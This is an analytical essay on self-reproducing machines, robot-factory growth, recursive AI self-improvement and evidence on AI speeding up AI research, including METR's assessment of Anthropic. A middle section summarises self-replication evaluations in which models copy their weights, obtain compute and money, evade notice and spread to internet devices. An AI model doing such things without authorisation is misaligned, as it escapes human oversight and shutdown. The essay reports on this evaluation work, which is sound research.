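For the first four months, the three kinds of factory double at the same rate. After that, the incomplete ones stop doubling and add the same number every month. Raising closure from 95 to 99 percent makes that number five times as large, but it still stays constant from month to month. It can grow only if the suppliers deliver more. If their deliveries rise by 3 percent a year, the number of new factories a month will eventually rise by 3 percent a year too.

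The percentage also doesn't measure how hard the missing parts are to make. A robot factory that made everything except computer chips would have very high closure by weight, but it would still depend completely on one of the most difficult manufacturing processes in the world.

Robot makers already face a mild version of this problem. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that supplies of most components could keep up with growth. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement at a joint. Current supply limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Manufacturers made roughly 16,000 in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months, so at that pace they would reach the limit in about two and a half years. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond, but that depends on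 how fast people build gearbox factories, not on what the robots do.

### Herds, car plants and robot factories

Wild horses with enough grass increase by about 15 to 20 percent a year, so a herd doubles in four or five years. A car plant may build a thousand cars a day, but it doesn't build other car plants. Car plants therefore have no doubling time of their own, and their number grows only when people decide to build more.

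| | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Wild horse herd | Horses | 4 to 5 years |
| American farms, 1840 to 1900 | Horses and mules | About 26 years |
| Car plant | Nothing, without people | None of its own |
| Robots of all kinds | Yearly output | About 3 years on average |
| Humanoid robots, 2022 to 2025 | Yearly output | 6 months |
| Robot factories that build robot factories | The factories | About 1 year at first (estimate) |

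The American farm animals in the table multiplied far more slowly than horses can, because farmers bred only as many as they had work for. The number of humanoid robots has grown much faster than a horse population can, although no robot factory reproduces itself. There are still very few of these robots, and a small industry can double quickly by taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy.

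The last row comes from work on what some researchers call an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated that such a system could copy itself about once a year using present-day physical technology, if AI did all the mental work. They expected an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers, to raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In a much later stage, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

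The yearly figure is easier to judge with a simple model. Suppose a complex of mines, power stations and factories takes *T* months to produce output worth as much as the complex itself, and that a share *s* of this output goes into expanding it. If we ignore wear, it doubles every

(ln 2) × *T* / *s* months.

With *T* at 18 months and all output reinvested, the complex doubles in about twelve and a half months. If half of the output goes to people as houses and refrigerators, doubling takes 25 months. Doubling in a year is therefore plausible for a system that is productive enough, but it also depends on how much of the output its owners reinvest, and they may well prefer to make goods for people.

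The estimate also assumes that the robots can do every job in the supply chain, from mining copper to making chips. If they could do only 95 percent of the work, growth would again depend on the remaining 5 percent. Christiano also found that machines lag furthest behind living things in manufacturing, because robots can't grow from grass as horses do.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and how natural resources might limit it. Growth would soon reach those limits. If a one-tonne machine doubled every week, its descendants would weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes after 40 weeks, roughly the weight of everything people have ever built. Some water plants can double in well under a week, so fast copying is physically possible. But those plants stop once they cover a pond, and they need only light, water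 and a few nutrients.

### Copying a model and making a chip

*From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, distinguishes logical self-reproduction, which happens in software, from physical self-reproduction, which happens in hardware. AI models are very good at logical self-reproduction but can't reproduce physically.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy it in about two minutes. No animal reproduces anything as complicated so quickly. The copy also has every skill the original had, while a foal has to learn to pull a plough.

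A computer can use the file in both of the ways von Neumann described. It can copy the numbers without interpreting them, or use them to compute the model's answers. But the file doesn't describe the computer itself, which corresponds to von Neumann's constructor.

The number of available chips limits how many copies of an AI system can run at once. If each copy needs four chips and there are 40,000, then 10,000 copies can run at once, and making a million more files won't change that. People build the chips in factories that cost billions of dollars, using materials and equipment from all over the world. An AI system might help to design a chip or run a factory, but present-day systems are very far from closure.

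### Tests of AI self-replication

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested whether AI systems can do the software part without help. They told two systems to start a separate running copy of themselves on the same machine. One used Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, and succeeded in 5 of 10 trials. The other used Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion weights, and succeeded in 9 of 10.

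The task was less dramatic than the paper's title. Pan and colleagues told the systems to replicate and supplied eight data-centre chips, enough for two full copies, so the systems didn't have to obtain anything themselves. The failures were often elementary. In three trials, the Llama system didn't work out how to replicate at all. In another failed trial, a system that couldn't get its copy running shut down the model it was using.

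The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested a wider range of steps. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results on 11 tasks from its RepliBench test, which cover obtaining model weights and computing power, installing the model and keeping it running. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

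Models did better at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing themselves and keeping access. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete all these steps in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four steps, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four 13 percent of the time. The institute considered success in real conditions unlikely, and had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

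*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer completed many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with only 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the usual rate.

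Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics have a more basic objection, that the experiments don't show self-replication because the model in control was running somewhere else. As in the thimble objection, a machine that installs a different machine makes something that is not of its own kind.

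The critics are right about what the experiments have demonstrated, but their objection is weaker as a reason to expect that it won't happen. Small models have been improving quickly, and if one running on such a device learned to do what the controlling model did, the objection would no longer apply.

Even then, the model would be copying only its software. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines AI self-replication as an agent putting its weights, code and supporting software onto other machines without supervision, so those machines must already exist. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of copies might double within days. Suppose doubling takes three days, and there are a million suitable devices that can each hold one copy. Starting from one copy, the model would fill them all in about two months. After that, it could spread only as fast as people plugged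 in new devices, and it would lose copies if they repaired or unplugged old ones. It would therefore be more like a virus in a population of hosts than a herd of horses, which can breed.

### What dependence limits

A machine that can't reproduce may be as capable as any other at a given job. Tractors, which can't reproduce, replaced horses. Butler's treatise gives the example of ants and bees, most of which never breed but gather and store the colony's food. It suggests that a few kinds of machine might likewise do all the breeding while the others work.

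A machine that can't reproduce itself is limited in how fast it can multiply once outside supplies run short. This can affect what machines achieve together, since ten thousand copies of a model can try more approaches to a problem than one can. But people are willing to provide the chips for those copies, so in practice the limit has been money and manufacturing.

It also limits independence, because a company can stop buying chips for a model or switch off the ones it has, and the model can't replace them. This is a real safeguard, but Butler's treatise points out that people also depend on machines. It estimates that people would die out within six weeks if they lost all their machines, all machine-made food and the knowledge of how to make more machines. Six weeks may be an exaggeration, but a hospital or power company that relied on an AI system would find it hard to switch the system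 off.

Self-reproduction probably depends on capability more than the reverse, at least for machines as elaborate as robots. A factory that could make all its own parts would still have to cope with impure ore, a cracked furnace or a flooded road. At present, people deal with these problems. An oyster can reproduce without solving such problems because it releases millions of eggs and needs only a few to survive. A robot factory that cost ten billion dollars and took a year to build would have to be much better prepared.

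## AI that improves AI

A factory that copies itself produces more factories of the same quality, but a machine that designs a better machine might achieve much more. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such a machine would leave human intelligence far behind, and forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" still rely on his brief argument.

Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. This machine would be the best design people had managed by then, so it could presumably design something better than itself. The improved machine could do the same, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, if the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

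The argument doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. Its premise about design is mostly right, but designing an AI system also involves experiments, which take chips and time as well as thought. A machine that surpasses any individual also may not surpass people working together. Large companies designed today's leading models, so a machine would have to outdo a whole company to take over the job. Copying the machine could help, because ten thousand copies of a good designer would amount to a large company.

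The last step is the weakest, because Good gives no reason why the improvements should stay large. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50 percent better, which designs one that is 25 percent better, then 12.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but none is even 2.4 times as good as the original.

### Four kinds of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for at least four processes, and only one of them is the process Good described.

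The oldest analogy for AI that improves AI is using a tool to make better tools. Nineteenth-century mechanics used lathes to cut the screws for more accurate lathes. A compiler, the program that translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run, can also work on itself. If programmers change a compiler so that it produces faster programs, then run it on its own code, the new copy of the compiler is faster too. Repeating the process with the new copy brings no further gain, because it uses the same methods, so a programmer has to come up with another idea to make it faster.

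A program can also get better at one fixed task, as AlphaZero did by playing itself. In a related test, Anthropic has each new model speed up the same piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that by April 2026 Mythos Preview could make it about 52 times as fast. But people chose the task, and a model that sped up the code far more might still be unable to choose which experiments are worth running with it.

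AI can speed up human researchers by writing their code, running their experiments or finding their mistakes. In a closed loop, AI does all of the research to produce a better AI, which then does the research for the next one. Most discussion of "recursive self-improvement" is about how close AI-assisted research has come to a closed loop.

The similar names of AI methods such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" are confusing because the methods change different parts of a system. One system may redraft an answer without learning anything permanent. Another may train on text it wrote, or change the way it scores its own work. Very few methods try to improve the research process itself.

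All of these methods need a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. The most reliable test is a program that checks mathematical proofs, and the least reliable is a model's evaluation of its own work. Methods with reliable tests have shown the most improvement so far. With an unreliable test, a system can keep rewarding the same mistake, and models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to lose variety. This is a problem for a closed loop, because no program can check whether a research question is worth asking. Reviewers rejected some agents' conference papers even though those agents had plenty of AI feedback.

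The philosopher Magnus Vinding, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is likely, points out that machines have long helped to improve machines. For example, engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades without causing an explosion. AI helping to build AI therefore has a precedent.

The reply is that people have always done an essential part of the work, so progress has depended on how much of it they could do. The robot factories that made 95 percent of their own parts were likewise limited by the outside suppliers of the rest. This long history is good evidence about improvement loops that still need people, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the last human contribution became unnecessary.

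### When the loop speeds up

Whether a closed loop would accelerate depends on whether better AI researchers can outpace the growing difficulty of the research. A simple model makes this exact. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of compute, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of *A* is

*c* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If it is 1, doubling the labour doubles the growth rate, and if it is lower, some of the extra work is wasted, perhaps because researchers try the same ideas. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling of *A* reduces the growth rate by about 29 percent unless more labour makes up for it.

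With human researchers, *L* grows only when a company hires. If *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 1.3, the company must roughly triple its research staff each time *A* doubles, just to keep *A* growing at the same rate.

If AI does the research, *L* grows with *A*. Setting *L* equal to *A* turns the growth rate into

*c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if *λ* is greater than *β* and falls if *λ* is smaller. The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes a year.

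| Doubling of *A* | *λ* = 0.8, *β* = 0.3 | *λ* = 0.8, *β* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |
| All five | 34 months | 135 months |

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into 41 months. No real system can do that, so some limit that the formula omits would have to stop it first. In the slowing case, the software keeps improving for ever without an explosion, even though AI does all the research. If *λ* and *β* are equal, *A* doubles every year.

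Doubling the quality of software might much more than double the research labour it supplies, although the simple version assumes the two grow in proportion. A model that often fails at week-long experiments contributes little to them, but a modest improvement could make it useful for hundreds. If doubling *A* multiplies *L* by four, then *L* grows as *A*², and progress accelerates whenever 2*λ* is greater than *β*. People who agree on how hard ideas are to find may still disagree about whether an explosion will happen, because they expect different amounts of useful labour from the next model.

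### The work that stays slow

The formula also treats research labour as one thing, when some parts of research may be much harder to speed up than others. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 10 of them are spent on things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a training run. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, making it 5.3 times as fast overall. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI does it instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can be at most ten times as fast.

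If a share *f* of the work can't be sped up, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/*f*. Reducing *f* from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold. Automating the last few percent may therefore add more speed than all the earlier automation.

But the limit applies only if researchers keep doing the same mix of work. They might replace one long training run with many small experiments, or take up projects that need less waiting. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used figures from Anthropic to estimate how flexible the mix is. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers had spent half their time coding, and each unit of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only double the amount of code, by freeing the coding time for the other work. Since the increase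 was eightfold, either researchers can change the mix or much of the extra code is of little use.

Some of it probably is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa says that METR's own staff now produce a lot of barely useful code they would never have written by hand. His calculation covers coding and the rest of a researcher's job, so it doesn't settle whether a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back a laboratory full of very fast researchers.

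### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, which worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to try them.

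Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
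|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 percent interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. Changing the assumption about how the difficulty of test questions varies gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier figures being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

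METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the change, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

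AI still improves AI mainly by speeding up people's work. METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make major contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what the evidence meant, even with access to it.

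There were other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment, though none of this suggests that the estimate is too high or too low.

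Anthropic had given a more cautious account in August, when it reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the speedup was more than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

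### A jump, a late start or a loop

An acceleration might have several causes, with different implications for future progress. One possibility is a single jump, after which progress returns to its old speed. Results from public models alone are consistent with this, because much of the gain came with Anthropic's Mythos models. Unreleased models make it less likely, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A forum user who redrew the graph, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks the data also fit a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate.

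The blogger Nostalgebraist makes a better objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts. OpenAI's progress also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents with that because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

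Anthropic's unreleased models don't refute this explanation, since OpenAI's speedup also lasted. METR partly agrees, because it thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for believing that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, along with other material. The evidence that progress accelerated is therefore better than the public evidence that AI caused it.

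Even if AI did cause it, we can't tell from the result whether *λ* is greater than *β*. When AI first becomes useful for research, the supply of labour jumps and progress speeds up in both columns of the earlier table. The growth rate keeps rising afterwards, without faster growth in compute, only in the accelerating case. METR's figure is a single average for the year after October 2025, so it can't show whether the growth rate keeps rising.

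### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Doubling the overall pace may require AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates a factor of about ten in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates software progress from growth in training compute. Suppose that each used to multiply a model's effective compute by three every year, for a total factor of nine. Twice that pace means 9 × 9 = 81 a year. If training compute still supplies a factor of three, software has to supply 27, or three threefold improvements a year instead of one, so software progress has tripled. If software had accounted for two-thirds of the earlier progress, it would have to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between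 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step allows for experiments, which need compute as well as researchers. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas model:

research = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5.

With the same compute, doubling research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. This gives a researcher speedup of between four and nine times.

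Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring used to make up for this, but hiring has not accelerated, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra thinks the speedup has to be around tenfold after several months, although it could be substantially more or less.

This differs from giving each researcher nine assistants, because large teams waste time on coordination. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition, under which employees would do everything faster, including meetings and thinking. It described even a fourfold speedup of this kind as very unlikely when Anthropic suggested one in the spring.

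Cotra's arithmetic is sound, but it magnifies any error in the starting figure. The next table repeats the first two steps for several of METR's estimates. It assumes that half of the earlier progress came from software and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. The last column uses a slightly larger exponent for labour, 0.55, which Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Overall progress compared with before | Researcher speedup, labour exponent 0.5 | Researcher speedup, labour exponent 0.55 |
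|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.9 times | 6.0 times | 5.1 times |
| 2.9 times | 16 times | 13 times |

METR's alternative methods thus allow anything from a small improvement to a speedup well beyond Cotra's. The choice between the two exponents affects the result much less. Kwa's own figure for doubling the pace of research and development is only 3.5, mainly because he doesn't separate training compute from software as Cotra does.

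A smaller exponent would make the required speedup larger. If labour had an exponent of only 0.3, progress at 1.9 times the old rate would imply that researchers had become about 20 times as fast. Someone who thinks compute matters far more than researchers should therefore doubt that AI caused the acceleration, because AI would have had to speed up researchers enormously.

Cotra's estimate has some independent support. Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. But they were answering informal Slack polls by choosing emoji, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about that much.

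People report smaller gains from AI when asked about the value of their work than when asked about their speed. In a survey of AI use published in May, METR (2026) found that people typically estimated a 3x increase in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work. The estimates differ partly because some of the work people do faster has little value.

Kwa's estimate from code is lower too. If half of a researcher's work is coding, and code output rises eightfold while everything else stays the same, the Cobb–Douglas model gives a speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI is less helpful with difficult code, and to about 2 if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5. His figure covers the spring and ignores any help with work other than coding, so both it and Cotra's figure for October could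 be right. But a rise from 2.5 to 10 in a few months would need very fast improvement or a lot of help beyond coding. A speedup of three to six seems to fit all the evidence better than one of ten.

### Whether it will continue

Cotra suggests that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires the growth rate to keep rising, and it might not, for several reasons.

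Most of the evidence covers tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. At OpenAI, agents' abilities are uneven even within AI research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, based on the company's data, that agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours and succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs. But they fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

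AI can already speed up a laboratory without having good judgment, because the staff can supply it. If people choose the experiments and agents carry them out, progress on well-specified tasks is useful straight away. But the human choices stay slow, so they limit the total gain in the same way as the ten days of waiting.

Compute is the other likely limit. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better models. A shortage of chips for experiments would weaken the middle stage. Davidson argues that a doubling of progress without faster growth in compute already rules out the most severe version of this bottleneck, which some economists have defended. The bottleneck could still appear later, which he thinks was always more plausible.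 Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers couldn't discover them without more training compute.

OpenAI may already be meeting such a limit. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in a forum post, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, that the company's researchers have used coding agents much more since July, and that each contributor's code output has risen steeply. Yet the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. A shortage of chips would explain this, but so would larger or better-chosen experiments. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress behind its figures for code and experiments.

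METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding. Compute is also still growing, by about threefold a year according to Kwa. In his model, that growth multiplies total research input by about 1.6 even if labour stays the same. A shortage of compute would therefore more likely slow the acceleration than stop progress.

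If ideas are getting harder to find, *β* is high, and AI systems that do research could improve quickly while progress slowed. Davidson replies that some recent progress, such as in reinforcement learning, was easier than expected. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should take this reply more seriously, because if the extra labour didn't come from AI, a given amount of research must have produced more than before. But the next method may not be as productive, and researchers may have already used up the easiest gains from reinforcement learning.

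Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow, and he remains unsure whether one will. This is a sensible reading of METR's result, which is much better evidence of the labour that models now supply than of how far labour alone can improve them. Davidson adds that full automation would probably make progress two or three times as fast even if it never accelerated further, and he doubts that people could cope with that.

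The writer Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Anthropic trains each new Claude model with help from the previous one, on chips that other companies make, and Claude doesn't rewrite its own weights between conversations. This counts as self-improvement only if the self is the whole company rather than a single model. That is much less strange, since companies have long used their products to make better ones.

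The choice of word doesn't affect the growth rate, because growth in the formula depends only on better software supplying more research labour, but it does matter when judging whether anyone could stop the process. OpenAI says that its staff still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. As long as that is true, someone can decline to start the next training run, though a competitor may start one instead.

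## Whether AI is unlike every earlier technology

AI already does part of the work of improving AI, which sets it apart from technologies such as the tractor. Forecasters disagree about how much this matters. Some expect AI to change the economy slowly, as electricity did, because most of the obstacles lie outside the technology itself. Others think earlier technologies are a poor guide because AI can invent things.

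### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. They use "normal" to put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, not to call it unimportant. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* begins with four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention, a code editor with built-in AI is the product, and people who make simple apps with it are the early adopters. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't make a hospital or a court adapt faster.

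The next premise is that developers often learn what to fix only when people use the product. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing itself. After about 20 years of development, Waymo's cars still weren't available for trips on freeways or in snow. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra gives another reason for delay, which is that people may not want to be guinea pigs while developers fix a system's bugs.

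Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI can't remove these obstacles by improving its own design. One of their examples is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital with that experience has good reason to test the next tool slowly, however capable it is. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), extends this argument to AI that improves AI, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

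Finally, they expect AI to far surpass people at only a few real-world tasks. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The result of an election, for example, depends partly on chance, so even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong, and they think that trained human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy.

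Narayanan and Kapoor are not impressed by how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users, since it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. They add that nearly a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Rebuilding a job around a chatbot takes much longer than trying one.

### How electricity reached the factory

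The historical evidence for this view comes largely from the economic historian Paul David, whose *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) compared computers with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Economists at the time were puzzled that productivity was barely growing even though companies everywhere were buying computers. David pointed out that electricity had been just as disappointing at first.

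Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work, the big gains came about forty years later. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

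For about thirty years before 1919, American manufacturers increased their output relative to labour and capital by less than 1 percent a year, or at most 35 percent over the whole period. From 1919 to 1929, they increased it by 76 percent. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

Factory owners at first used electricity much as they had used steam. One large motor turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to a group of machines. In the 1920s more of them gave every machine its own motor, which let them remove the shafts and build lighter, single-storey factories. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and repair one department without stopping the whole plant.

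Few owners had done this earlier because their old factories still worked, and replacing them would have lost money. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. By the 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before, so manufacturers had more reason to reorganise. David and Wright conclude that technology alone can't explain the surge.

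The forty-year delay therefore had several causes, and some were accidents of American history. A law firm that adopts AI may have to change what its junior staff do, how it charges clients and who answers for mistakes, but it doesn't have to abandon a building full of drive shafts. The IMF (2025) describes a similar pattern in which steam power moved workers into factories, electricity changed production lines and computers changed offices, each after a delay. David later defended his comparison against sceptics who thought electrification and computerisation had little in common. The history of the dynamo is good evidence that a powerful technology can take a long time to raise productivity, but it gives little reason to expect AI to take forty years.

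### A technology that invents

The opposing argument is that AI, unlike these earlier technologies, might itself supply more of the capability needed for progress. People invented the dynamo, improved it and worked out how to rearrange factories around it, so progress depended on how many capable people were working on those problems. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, sets out the usual version of the argument, a modern form of Good's intelligence explosion, but doubts that automating AI research would by itself produce superintelligence in every field.

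| | AI as normal technology | AI as an inventor |
|---|---|---|
| What held earlier technologies back? | Products, habits, organisations and laws, which change slowly | The supply of people able to improve and apply them |
| Does AI face the same limit? | Yes, because the obstacles are outside the machine | Less and less, as AI does more of this work |
| How does AI improve? | Often through use in the real world | Largely through research, which AI can speed up |
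| How far can it surpass people? | Not far at most tasks that matter | Far, at least in research |
| Which past cases are a guide? | Electricity, computers and the internet | None directly |

The two sides could agree completely about the history of electricity and still disagree about the second and third rows. Those rows are about what AI can do, so evidence about AI is more directly relevant to them than David's research.

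*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor inferring from AI's slow effects that it is a normal technology, since the effects of a new kind of technology may be gradual at first. The objection is logically sound, so slow adoption so far is weak evidence against the inventor argument. But the objection makes that argument harder to test.

Sceptics complain that nothing could count against the claim that AI is unlike every earlier technology. If someone cites the record of past technologies, defenders of the claim say that superintelligence belongs to no earlier reference class. If someone points to a shortage of chips or data, they say that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it. Because the future system is so vaguely specified, they can always say it differs from a past case in whatever way suits their argument. People with the same facts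 can then hold very different estimates of the danger, and no observation brings them closer together. Sceptics add that historians still argue about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so we should distrust confident deductions about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

This is a fair complaint about anyone who answers every obstacle with "enough intelligence". But a forecaster who gives a mechanism can make predictions, and the claim that AI will take over invention leads to several that might fail:

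- AI research should keep accelerating as AI does more of it. If AI does most of the research at the leading companies by 2030, and software is improving no faster than in 2026, the central claim is wrong.
- AI should speed up its own adoption. The time between a model passing realistic tests of a job and companies relying on it for that job should shrink with each generation. If it stays the same for five years, AI isn't removing the obstacles that delayed earlier technologies.
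- Invention should speed up outside AI, mathematics and software. If drug development and materials science are no faster after several years of capable AI researchers, then AI can invent only where a computer can quickly check the result.

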